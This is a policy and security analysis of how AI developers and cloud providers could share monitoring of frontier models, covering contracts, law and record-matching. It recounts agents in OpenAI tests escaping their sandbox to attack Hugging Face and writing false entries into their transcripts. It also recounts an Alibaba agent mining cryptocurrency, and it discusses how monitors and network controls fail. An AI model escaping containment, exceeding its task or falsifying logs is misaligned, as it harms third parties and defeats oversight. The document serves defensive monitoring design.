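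In their public accounts, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Modal do not credit any cloud provider with raising an alert. OpenAI attributes the alerts of 27 June and 19 July to a cybersecurity monitoring tool, and Hugging Face attributes its discovery to its own detection system. Modal mentions no alert of its own. Wijk and colleagues report that Hugging Face contacted Modal on 13 July to get the agents locked out of the customer's sandbox, so the victim warned the provider.

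A provider may still have alerted a customer privately. OpenAI does not name the maker of its monitoring tool, which could be a cloud company's product. In the Alibaba case, the cloud company's firewall raised alerts about an agent in training, so providers can sometimes detect this kind of activity.

OpenAI's cloud provider probably had records of some steps on 19 July, including the creation of the load balancers. To recognise these steps as suspicious, the provider would have needed to know that OpenAI's research environment did not need to be open to the internet. OpenAI could have told the provider this in advance or blocked such changes itself. OpenAI introduced controls against internet-facing load balancers on 20 July.

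### Would a reasoning monitor have stopped the attack?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Agents first extracted data from Hugging Face early on 11 July, so the page would have arrived by early on 10 July, which should have given staff enough time to end the tests.

The claim is plausible because the agents had been on the internet since 8 July and discussed their plans openly. In reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote, one agent reacted to the message board with "OH MY GOD!" Others recognised that the attack was outside their task before joining it. A monitor that read such passages would have found plenty to flag.

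But OpenAI ran this test itself and in hindsight, and it has not published how many harmless runs the same monitor would have flagged. In these tests, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to exploit software. If the monitor had wrongly paged staff about 0.5% of 20,000 runs, they would have had to sort through 100 false alarms along with the real one. The outside investigation did not cover the monitor, so it does not provide a false-alarm rate either.

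A monitor that reads tool calls also needs an accurate record of them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. About 7% of the transcripts contained such false entries, all of them small and obvious tests as far as the investigators could tell. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors and graders ultimately receive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. Still, the agents had to take visible steps before they could falsify anything, and they made little effort to hide their reasoning, so the monitor would probably have had some warning signs.

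Paging staff might not have led them to stop the tests. An internal team had observed disallowed internet access more than six weeks before the breach, and the port-sweep alert came two weeks before it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its new escalation rules are meant to make staff act on alerts they cannot explain, which might matter more than an extra day of warning.

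### Whether these were ordinary mistakes

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks how the attack differs from the Morris worm, an experimental self-copying program that escaped from a computer lab and spread across the early internet in 1988. A sceptic could argue that the 2026 break-in needs no new theory of AI security, because it resulted from ordinary configuration errors that standard practice would have prevented.

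Hugging Face's own account gives this argument considerable support. In the account, excerpted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company calls the individual weaknesses "familiar". They include unsafe processing of datasets, exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access and credentials that stayed valid too long. The company says a capable human attacker could have exploited the same flaws. Modal likewise advises customers to require a login for anything open to the internet and to limit outgoing connections. If the owner of the misused application had done both, the agents would have found it much harder to use as a base.

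OpenAI also made familiar mistakes, such as giving many workloads the same credential. On 19 July, agents took over a server with a publicly known flaw in its operating system, and another group of agents recovered a signing key that earlier agents had left where anyone on the network could read it. The error at Irregular was even simpler: its test machines were connected to the internet by mistake.

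The argument works less well for the agents' escape from OpenAI's network. They exploited flaws in Artifactory that nobody had previously reported, so no update existed to fix them. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI staff with reporting eight security flaws. OpenAI responded to the first compromise in a fairly standard way, by shutting down the service, replacing it and blocking the known flaw, but agents soon found another way out.

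Standard practice also includes giving a program only the access it needs. A hacking test should not need a route to the live internet, even through a package service. OpenAI could have prepared the packages in advance and put them on a server with no outside connection. This would have blocked the route through Artifactory even if Artifactory had unknown flaws, although agents might have found another route. OpenAI says it chose the earlier arrangement to balance security against usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time. But by 27 June its own staff had seen agents using Artifactory to move through the network, and OpenAI could have removed the connection after the outage instead of leaving it in place.

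The agents' persistence made small mistakes more dangerous. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, most of which led nowhere. Few earlier attackers had the patience to look everywhere, so a company could make a few errors without being breached. Suppose a company has 200 security settings, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. An intruder with time to try ten would find an error about 10% of the time, while agents that tried all 200 would find at least one about 87% of the time.

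The failed attempts also made the successful ones harder to find. Hugging Face says it had to connect thousands of weak signals across several systems while the agents kept trying new routes. In the arithmetic at the start of this section, 1,000 attempts produced 900 useful alerts, but in practice so many alerts can leave staff unable to tell which ones matter.

Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The record fits that view, but it also shows many problems that better controls could fix. Stricter configuration would probably have prevented this attack, but it would not have helped the responders who looked at a real warning on 27 June and decided the run could continue.

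### OpenAI's changes to isolation and monitoring

OpenAI now argues that every security goal needs several overlapping, independent safeguards, and that nobody should assume any one is fully reliable. It first blocked all outbound network access from the affected research environment and removed Artifactory from it. For the longer term, it is rebuilding the environment on the assumption that agents will sometimes take over a container, a server or a whole cluster.

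OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in a virtual-machine sandbox, which separates it from the underlying server more strongly than a container does. Separate network controls apply at the sandbox and the surrounding cluster. OpenAI bars these workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another service, though some may use a store of saved web pages. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services they can still reach, and adding controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries.

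Two sets of network controls are more useful if an agent cannot defeat both in the same way. OpenAI does not say whether the same administrator accounts or software control both sets. This matters because the secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. An agent with access to a company's central store of secrets may be able to open a barrier and interfere with the monitoring that should detect it. OpenAI calls for additional safeguards against attacks on the security systems themselves.

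OpenAI is introducing a common minimum level of monitoring across its research environments, covering identity requests, network traffic and control plane activity. It is adding sensors on the servers to look for programs that gain unexpected privileges. It also plans to set traps, which could include fake passwords. No legitimate job needs to use a fake password, so an alert that one has been used should rarely be false, even during a hacking test.

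OpenAI will use its own models to attack these environments regularly and check that the safeguards still work. Such tests can try several layers at once, so they could reveal shared weaknesses that are missed when each layer is tested separately. The company is also building a tool to stop all evaluations of a given type, so that responders don't have to track down each run.

Clearer instructions to the model may also help. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym fell to less than 1% of its earlier level when the agents used Codex's instructions and supporting software. The change takes little effort, but a layer that depends on the model following instructions is weakest when the model has already begun to ignore them.

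The DNS escape of September 2026 was an early test of the new arrangements. The network barrier failed again, but the transcript monitor did not depend on the DNS settings, so the error that let the model escape did not also hide the escape from the monitor.

Both of those layers belonged to OpenAI. A cloud company could add another layer by keeping its own network and control plane records where even a customer's administrator cannot alter them, but OpenAI's published plan does not mention any monitoring role for its cloud providers.

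## Deciding who watches for which danger

It is safer to make either the developer or its compute provider responsible for each danger than to divide the monitoring by layer, with the provider watching the machines and the developer watching the model. Most dangers leave traces in both layers, so each company may assume that the other is looking.

### Four tests

Four questions help to choose that company:

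1. Who holds the signal? The provider's own systems count chip-hours, for example, while the company that operates a model usually holds the prompts.
2. Whose alerts are more often right? Two companies may notice the same transfer of data, but only one may know that it is a routine backup.
3. Who is independent of the suspect? A company that would lose money or reputation from an alert has a reason to look less carefully.
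4. Who can act? An alert does little good at a company that cannot cut a connection, close an account or stop a run.

The company with the best information about a danger may not be independent enough to monitor it. A developer knows better than anyone whether it is training a large model, but it is also the suspect if it has not declared the run. When the better-informed company would gain by staying silent, the more independent company should do the monitoring. Accuracy and speed matter more than independence when both companies want to catch the culprit.

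In the table below, the "lead" is the party that employs people to investigate alerts and is accountable for what it misses. The "backup" runs a narrower check on records the lead does not control. The "operator" is the company that runs a model for customers, which may be the developer or a cloud company.

| Danger | Holds the signal | More often right | Independent | Can act | Lead | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
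| Undeclared large training run | Both | Developer, if honest | Provider | Both | Provider | Regulator or auditor |
| Stolen accounts | Both | Developer | Both | Both | Developer | Provider |
| Weights leaving the network | Both | Developer | Both, unless the thief is an employee | Provider fastest | Provider | Developer |
| Customer misuse | Operator | Operator | Neither fully | Operator | Operator | The other company |
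| Agent acting outside its task | Mainly developer | Developer | Provider | Both | Developer | Provider or sandbox company |
| Stolen weights run elsewhere | Thief's provider | Developer | Both | Thief's provider | Thief's provider | Developer |

#### Undeclared training runs

The provider leads here because it can count chip-hours without relying on what the developer reports. If the developer declares its large runs in advance, the provider only has to compare the declaration with the chip-hours it billed. The backup has to be an outside body, such as a regulator or auditor, because a developer cannot usefully check itself. That body could also add up what one developer has rented from several providers, which no single provider can do.

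#### Stolen accounts

The developer is better placed than the provider to notice when someone has stolen an account that its staff use to control their rented machines. It knows when an engineer is on holiday or has left the project, so it can tell a strange login from an ordinary one. The provider is a useful backup because it can keep its own copy of the log of administrative actions (the control plane log), which a thief with administrator rights cannot delete. It may also notice the same attacker trying other customers' accounts.

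#### Weights leaving the network

A thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy a two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes. The provider can block the connection without waiting for anyone, and an intruder in the developer's systems cannot switch off the provider's flow records. The developer knows better which transfers are innocent, but it can share much of that knowledge in advance by giving the provider a list of approved destinations and scheduled backups. The provider could then hold any large transfer to an unlisted address until the developer confirms it.

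A patient thief could spread the same two terabytes over 30 days, at about 0.8 megabytes per second, which might go unnoticed in ordinary traffic. The developer should therefore watch which people and programs open the weight files.

#### Customer misuse

The company that stores and reads the prompts should lead safety monitoring, and which company that is depends on the service. For Claude, it is AWS on Amazon Bedrock and Anthropic on Microsoft Foundry. The compute provider and the developer both earn money from the customer, so neither is fully independent. The backup company also has little information unless the lead company shares its findings, as AWS would have to do with Anthropic on Bedrock.

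#### Agents acting outside their task

The developer has to lead because it holds the task and the transcript. But its independence is weak, since a serious finding could delay its own model. To compensate, the provider or sandbox company can set an alert for any outside connection from an environment the developer has declared offline, a simple check that Irregular could have run.

#### Stolen weights run elsewhere

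Someone who steals a model will probably avoid the developer's own compute provider. The provider they use instead may see a large inference workload from an unfamiliar customer, but nothing that shows whose model it is. The developer could send other providers a hash of the stolen file to look for, but this would catch only a careless thief, since encrypting or converting the file changes the hash. If the thief offers the model to the public, the developer could also send it test questions and compare the answers with those of its own model.

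If a thief ran stolen model weights on their own machines, no compute provider would see anything. Monitoring helps least against this danger, which is a reason to spend more on preventing the theft.

### What the industry's frameworks assign

Cloud companies and industry groups have extended shared responsibility frameworks to AI, but mainly for businesses that buy or build AI applications. These frameworks are less useful to a developer that trains its own models.

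#### Microsoft

Microsoft divides an AI system into three layers. The platform layer runs the model, the application layer connects the model to users and data, and the usage layer covers how people use it. As with other cloud services, a customer that builds on rented infrastructure has more to secure than one that buys a finished product such as Copilot.

Microsoft calls for a safety system at the platform layer to filter harmful inputs and outputs, and a second at the application layer to inspect the text sent to the model and the model's exchanges with plugins and data sources. An agent's tool calls could pass through the second system, but its purpose is to protect the application from malicious activity. Microsoft does not assign anyone to watch for a model that goes outside its task when no attacker is involved.

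#### The Coalition for Secure AI and the Cloud Security Alliance

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project under the standards body OASIS. Its governing board approved the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) in May. The framework has five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. It defines eight roles, including the model provider, the application developer, the supplier of agent software, and the platform provider, a role that covers cloud companies.

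CoSAI's central rule is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. Its example is a chatbot that leaks personal data after an attacker slips instructions into a prompt. The model provider is accountable for the model's weakness to such attacks, the cloud company for keeping tenants apart, the application developer for letting the chatbot reach the data, and the business for how it classified the data. CoSAI expects that without such a division, each company would blame the next.

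For rented infrastructure, CoSAI makes the customer responsible for monitoring and guardrails, and the provider responsible for computing, storage and networking. The summary matrix is less clear because it marks every layer of rented infrastructure as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed", which its legend defines as opposites.

CoSAI goes further than Microsoft on agents. It calls for records of each agent's tool calls, messages to other agents, reasoning where available, and attempts to cross a boundary. It also sorts agents into six levels of autonomy. The user is accountable for agents that act only when told to, and the application developer for those that work under approval or supervision. At the two highest levels, the application developer shares accountability with the supplier of the agent software, which is hard to reconcile with the rule of one accountable party.

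The Cloud Security Alliance proposed its own shared responsibility model for generative AI in 2023. CoSAI classes this and Microsoft's as three-layer models, which it says do not address the boundaries of agentic systems or the governance of training data. According to CoSAI, AWS had not published a shared responsibility model for AI by May 2026.

#### How the frameworks would apply to OpenAI's tests

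In the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built the model, the application and the agents' environment, and was also the user. CoSAI's framework would therefore have made OpenAI accountable for nearly everything, including the monitoring. This makes clear who was at fault, but no outside company would have had the job of noticing that the agents had escaped. The framework lists only secure containers, isolation and performance monitoring as the platform provider's duties for agents.

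The framework also sets no penalties. CoSAI leaves consequences to law and contracts, and advises organisations to make sure that their contracts cover them.

### The case for giving providers four roles

Heim and colleagues would give compute providers much more to do. They point out that governments learn about advanced AI mostly from developers' own reports, and that developers have growing reasons to obscure the facts. Compute providers stand between governments and developers. Few providers are large enough to matter, each usually serves several developers, and all already keep billing records. Governments use other businesses in a similar way, such as by requiring banks to verify customers and airlines to check passengers.

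The proposal has four roles:

| Role | What the provider would do | How feasible Heim and colleagues judged it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect buildings, hardware and networks from thieves and saboteurs | Feasible against opportunists, but not against well-resourced, persistent experts |
| Record keeper | Keep records of customers and their use of computing | Highly feasible |
| Verifier | Check who customers are, what type of workload they run and how much computing it takes | Likely feasible for large workloads, but not for details of code or data |
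| Enforcer | Limit or cut off customers that break the rules | Highly feasible for an account, but not for one model |

A record keeper stores information and gives it to the government only when the law requires. A verifier has to compare the records with what the developer claims. Suppose a developer claims to be training five small models, each below a reporting threshold. The provider would check whether its records fit five small runs or one large one, and would ask the developer to explain any mismatch. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky activities and continuous monitoring for riskier ones.

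Enforcement could include measures short of closing an account, such as slowing a customer's access, stopping one workload or withholding machines until the developer proves that it has notified the government. Heim and colleagues want to keep enforcement separate from verification, because a provider may act on information from the police, and a failed check may call for a response other than cutting off computing.

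The proposal suits some of the six dangers better than others. Record keeping and verification work well for undeclared training runs, and later tests of workload classifiers support the judgement that a provider can recognise training, at least when jobs are small and undisguised. The proposal suits agents less well. Heim and colleagues give disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm as one example of enforcement, but they also judge that providers cannot act against a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. A provider that spotted such a system from its network traffic might have to shut down the developer's whole account.

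### Privacy and constitutional objections

In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) argues that some versions of these roles would violate the US Constitution. The objections concern government-required monitoring, so they depend heavily on what a law would make the provider do.

#### When a provider searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. It does not normally cover a search by a private company, unless the company is acting as the government's agent. Courts have considered whether online services act as government agents when they scan for child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires the services to report such material when they find it but not to look for it, and several appeals courts have ruled that companies that choose to scan are not government agents.

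Lu concludes that a law could require compute providers to report training runs they already know about. A law requiring them to search customers' training data would be much harder to defend. Providers do not currently search this data, and doing so would break their promises to customers, so they could hardly claim to be searching for their own reasons.

Privacy protection also depends on the type of record. The Supreme Court has held that callers have no constitutional privacy in the numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the phone company. Lu expects courts to treat computing purchases and usage logs the same way. Encrypted files probably have more protection, but courts have not settled the question, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption cannot create a right to privacy.

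Two appeals courts have ruled that investigators exceeded their authority by opening files that software had flagged but no employee had viewed, while two others have allowed it. A provider might therefore need a person to confirm a classifier's flag before sending it to the government, so every false alarm would take up more staff time.

#### When the government makes a provider speak

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to force companies to speak. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that make a business disclose plain, undisputed facts, if doing so isn't much of a burden. Lu thinks a rule requiring providers to report how much computing a customer used on a given date would pass. Requiring them to report whether the customer's model could help an attacker would be legally riskier, because they would have to give an opinion on something they may be unable to inspect.

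Lu also makes the more speculative argument that a law requiring providers to build a way around their own encryption would be compelled speech. Courts have accepted that some computer code is speech, but other scholars regard encryption software as a tool with no message. In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple write software to bypass an iPhone's security, but got into the phone another way before the courts had fully resolved the issue.

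#### How much the objections rule out

Most of what the table assigns to providers, such as names, payments, chip-hours and records of network connections, resembles the business records that Lu expects a government to be able to demand. It is far more doubtful that a government could order providers to read a tenant's memory or command lines. Lu accepts that the records that are easiest to collect are less useful for judging how dangerous a model is.

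A developer can also agree by contract to monitoring that a government could not easily impose. Many of the cases Lu relies on involve individuals' private files, so a court might be less protective of a company that rents 10,000 GPUs. But those GPUs can process conversations with millions of users, who have not negotiated anything with the compute provider.

### Providers with a stake in the developer

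Lu worries that providers would look too closely, but they may also have reasons to ignore problems. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. An investor profits when the developer releases a successful model, so an alert that delays the release costs the provider money both as an investor and as a seller of compute.

A false alarm can cost a compute provider millions of dollars in rent. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, a tenant with 10,000 GPUs pays $480,000 a day. If the provider stopped that tenant's work for two weeks and could not charge for the idle time, it would lose about $6.7 million, and perhaps the customer as well.

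Heim and colleagues note that competition authorities in the United States and Britain have scrutinized such partnerships. They expect their own proposal to have little effect on competition, because it would apply only to the largest providers and customers. Their argument doesn't settle whether an investor would report a company it partly owns.

A provider that competes with its tenant has the opposite problem. SpaceXAI, for example, would have no commercial reason to overlook an undeclared run by Anthropic. But it might learn trade secrets from the monitoring, or treat a doubtful alert as serious because delaying Anthropic would help its own models.

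Renting machines to a developer does not make a compute provider independent of it. The two companies can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which readings trigger a report, so that nobody at the provider has to decide whether to upset a large customer. An outside auditor could also check a sample of the alerts that the provider dismissed.

### What the law has asked of providers

#### The 2023 order and the 2024 proposal

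President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI included a duty for compute providers to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

By then, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) had proposed a rule to implement this duty and an older order from January 2021. According to the law firm Blank Rome, the rule would require US providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, and would let the department restrict certain foreigners' access to US cloud services. Providers would also have to report the training runs they knew about, with the customer's name, address, means of payment and network addresses.

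According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the proposal defined "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, which officials could infer from wilful blindness. A provider therefore could not escape the duty by deliberately looking away. But the proposal did not require providers to search, and an honest provider of confidential machines might not know.

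*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's archive of AI laws and proposals, listed the rule as not enacted in March 2025, and no final version is known to have followed. The department may still have a legal basis for finishing the identity checks, which rest on the 2021 order from Trump's first administration, but it no longer has one for the training-run reports. Even the full proposal would not have covered a US developer's undeclared training run, because it applied only to foreign customers.

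#### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have reached domestic customers as well. As Lu recounts, the bill's duties for developers applied above a computing threshold. A separate section covered companies that operate large computing clusters. When a customer rented enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to identify the customer, assess whether it meant to train such a model, keep records of its access and be able to shut its work down promptly.

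Those duties resemble the record keeper, verifier and enforcer that Heim and colleagues proposed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

#### The export rule of November 2026

One federal duty on data centres took effect in late 2026, although it is aimed at China's access to computing. On 19 November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published an interim rule restricting remote access to advanced chips. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), companies need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or certain other countries.

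The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". For a single chip, this is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives about 16,000 units:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would perform about 8 × 10²³ operations in 30 days, or 8% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The rule therefore covers customers much smaller than a frontier developer.

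If a data centre that bought its chips lawfully later begins to serve a restricted customer above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that may need a licence. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one. The limit covers linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting one customer's work among them.

The rule extends to the customer's customers. For example, it can apply when a data centre rents chips to a company in Singapore that trains a model for a company in China. A supplier must ask how a foreign data centre screens its customers. If the data centre refuses to answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A BIS rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 had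 already made customer screening a condition of licences for some chip exports to China.

Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing through the cloud. But BIS now maintains that its rules have forbidden some of these services since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The legal basis for this position is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the bill.

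The rule's main effect on safety monitoring is indirect. Data centres with restricted customers will have to find out who owns each customer and measure how much computing it receives, and they could use the same records to look for undeclared training. But the rule does not require anyone to check whether a model is dangerous, whether someone has stolen it or what an agent is doing. It also repealed a control on exports of advanced model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026), although the government had already said it would not enforce the framework containing that control.

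#### Laws that bind only developers

The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. In these rules, "provider" means the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, so a company that only rents out the machines has no duties under them. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing an earlier bill, also places its safety and reporting duties on frontier developers. It omits the earlier bill's section on cluster operators.

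These laws can still lead to monitoring by a compute provider if a developer asks for it as part of its own safety plan. The developer would then choose who monitors it and write the terms.

### Contract terms that fix the division

For most of the six dangers, then, what the provider does depends on its contract. Current terms do more to restrict providers' access than to assign them monitoring duties. AWS's customer agreement limits the company's access to customer content, and Lu reports that Microsoft denies its staff access by default and says it builds no back doors. Google's terms are looser and let it process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services. None of the three states that it will actively monitor customers' content for law enforcement.

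Cloud companies reserve the right to investigate suspected breaches of their rules. AWS's policy, for instance, forbids using its services for illegal activity or serious harm. But the right to investigate does not oblige a provider to look for breaches, so a developer should not count on monitoring that the provider has not promised.

A contract that shares the work would have to say what the provider may inspect, how long it keeps the records and who receives them. The following terms would fit the division proposed above:

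| Record | Inspect | Keep | Pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity and chip-hours | At any time | For several years after the contract ends | To a regulator, where the law requires |
| Network flow records and control plane logs | At any time, against the developer's list of expected activity | At least a year | To the developer, and to the victim of an attack |
| GPU counters | For jobs above an agreed size | Until someone has checked the run against its declaration | To an agreed auditor if the two do not match |
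| Main memory and command lines | After certain types of alert, or with consent | Until the investigation ends | To the developer's security team |
| Prompts and reasoning on rented machines | Not at all | Nothing to keep | The developer decides |

The one-year retention period for network records reflects how late developers have discovered incidents. In August 2026, Anthropic found that one of its models had broken into real systems in January. Large managed services usually keep prompts for at most 30 days. A provider that deleted its flow records that quickly would have had none left to compare with the model's transcript.

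The right to warn a victim needs its own clause. Without one, a provider that sees a tenant's machine attacking another company may hesitate, because the warning reveals something about its customer. A developer under suspicion has little reason to grant permission, so the provider should obtain it before the work starts.

Developers will want limits in return. The contract can limit access to the records to a small security team, bar the provider from using them for sales or its own AI research, and let the developer see who has opened them. These terms matter most when the provider competes with the developer. They are also reasonable when the provider has invested in the developer, because it could otherwise learn about a delayed model before other shareholders do.

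If a provider wants to share records with the police, vague wording in its terms may not be enough. Courts disagree about whether accepting a company's terms amounts to consent to a search. In one case Lu describes, the judge distinguished between a policy that mentioned law enforcement in passing and one that made clear the company would actively assist it. A provider that intends to report certain findings should therefore name those findings and the agency that will receive them.

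The terms also have to cover every company that holds part of the evidence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle data centres to the information about their customers' customers that the export rule now requires. Safety monitoring has the same problem when customers need information from their suppliers. Oracle does not operate the Abilene facility, so a contract between OpenAI and Oracle might not entitle either company to the building's power readings.

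## Joining infrastructure alerts to model transcripts

Even when a contract entitles a compute provider and a developer to some of each other's records, someone still has to match network connections to transcripts. Researchers at Alibaba had to do this after an AI agent on their own training servers triggered a firewall alert.

### The ROME incident

*Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers built ROME, an open model that uses tools to carry out programming and other tasks. They collected examples of agents working in sandboxes and trained the model partly by reinforcement learning. During this work, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security violations from their training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some like cryptocurrency mining.

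The team first took this for an ordinary security fault, such as a badly configured network rule or a break-in from outside. But the alerts recurred at irregular times in several runs. The researchers then compared the alert times with their own system measurements and the records of the reinforcement learning runs. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code. The model's logs showed the agent starting the steps that produced the traffic.

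The agent had opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer and used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. According to the paper, no task prompt had called for either. The researchers then analysed logs from the whole dataset for unsafe behaviour. They also tightened the model's restrictions and changed its training, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

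The firewall alerts alone had suggested a network fault or an intruder. The logs contained the explanation, but the researchers found it only by looking up the times of the alerts.

The matching times are limited evidence because an agent in training spends much of its time running code, so some alerts would coincide with tool use by chance. The paper doesn't give the number of alerts or the share that matched. The commands in the logs are better evidence, but the account of the incident does not quote them.

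Outsiders have also questioned which model was responsible. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons* noticed that the passage appears in the paper's section on data preparation. The agent could therefore have been one of the existing models that produced training examples for ROME. Another commenter quoted a later statement, attributed to Alibaba, that the model had been investigating unusual processor use for a security audit and had strayed from the task by simulating a cryptocurrency miner. The quotation is second-hand, and a simulation is hard to reconcile with the paper's account of mining that diverted GPUs from training. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) reports that neither Alibaba nor the lead author immediately responded to questions.

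If the later statement is right, the task was about security, and a reviewer would need to know that before judging the alerts. A reviewer could have checked this if the run's assigned task had been recorded with the firewall alert.

### Cooperation between separate companies

Alibaba Cloud and the research team belong to the same corporate group, so the case does not show that two separate companies would share information as readily. Cloud companies also sell managed firewalls to outside customers, and a customer with one would probably have received similar alerts. It could then have matched the alerts against its own records without giving the cloud company a transcript. Cooperation is harder when the developer needs more detail than the alert contains, or when the provider wants to know what caused it.

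IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the security company Manifold Security counted 59 publicly reported cases in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended. The companies took a median of 70 days from the first harmful action to disclose it, and fully explained the root cause in only 24% of cases. A developer might tell its compute provider much sooner than it tells the public, but these figures are a reason for the two to agree, before any incident, on how they will exchange records.

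### What both companies have to record

Two sets of records are easy to match if both include the same few details:

| Detail | Provider records | Developer records |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and end of each connection | Start and end of each tool call |
| Machine | Its identifier and network address | Which runs used it, and when |
| Run | A random run number attached to the job or machine | The same number on the transcript and every tool call |
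| Credential | Which credential made each request | Which run received that credential |
| Destination | Address contacted and bytes sent | Addresses that the task needs |
| Security test | Number of the declared test | The test's targets, dates and owner |

#### Clocks and machines

Both companies should record times in the same time zone and synchronise their clocks. This matters more as the number of agents grows. The software that manages ROME's sandboxes can run tens of thousands at once, although the paper does not give the number running when the alerts arrived.

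Suppose 10,000 agents each make a tool call every 20 seconds, or 500 calls a second altogether. If the provider's and developer's clocks may differ by up to 30 seconds in either direction, the developer has to search a minute of records, or 30,000 calls, to match an alert. A developer who knows which machine the alert concerns would have to search only 30 calls if ten agents share that machine. If the clocks also agreed to within a second, about one call would remain.

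However, sandboxes often reach the internet through a proxy, a server that forwards their traffic, so the provider's firewall may record only the proxy's address, not the sandbox's. ROME's sandbox manager includes a proxy that controls outgoing connections under rules set for each sandbox. A proxy like this can log which sandbox opened each connection, and the developer needs to keep that log. Another service in the same system forwards the agent's requests to the model, so it would be a convenient place to add the run number to the transcript.

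#### Credentials

Each run should have its own credential, which expires when the run ends. This would avoid the problem the shared credential caused in the Hugging Face incident.

#### Several machine events for one action

One line in a transcript can correspond to many events on the machine. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026) reports an early finding from Sysdig, which sells agent monitoring, that about seven processes appear at the operating-system level for each action in an agent's log. The ratio will vary with the task, but software that matches only one event to each action would leave most events unexplained.

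To avoid this, the developer can record which process started which and link the whole group to one tool call. This also helps when an agent starts a program that keeps running after the tool call ends. A search by time alone might link that program's connections to a later, harmless action.

Any connection that still has no matching tool call deserves attention. It could come from ordinary maintenance, an intruder, or an agent that has falsified its transcript.

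### How one company can question the other

A query between the companies can be short. Suppose the firewall notices a training machine sending data to an unfamiliar address at 02:14:

1. The provider sends the developer an alert number, the machine's identifier, the start and end times, the destination and the amount of data.
2. The developer's software finds the runs that were using the machine, and then the tool calls made at that time.
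3. It compares the destination with the list of addresses that the developer declared for the run.
4. It replies with the run number and one of three answers: expected, unexpected or no match.

The developer can also ask the provider questions. If its transcript monitor detects an agent trying to send a file to an outside address, the developer can ask whether the machine made the connection and how many bytes it sent. The answer helps distinguish a failed attempt from a real loss of data, and the provider does not need to know what was in the file.

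HarmonAIze, the design that Canini and colleagues propose for AI jobs, is a useful model for this exchange. Tenants state their requirements and limits, and the provider makes quick decisions within them. The provider also publishes events, such as a failure or a newly available GPU, and tenants subscribe to the ones they need. The provider can keep these updates coarse to avoid revealing details of its infrastructure.

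For safety monitoring, the limits could include a list of permitted destinations, and the events could include firewall alerts. But Canini and colleagues designed HarmonAIze for performance, efficiency and reliability, and they had not yet built a prototype. They leave the privacy of the exchange as an open problem. They add that the largest cloud customers may already have private interfaces with their providers for placing jobs and planning maintenance. A frontier developer could perhaps add safety queries to such an interface instead of waiting for a common standard.

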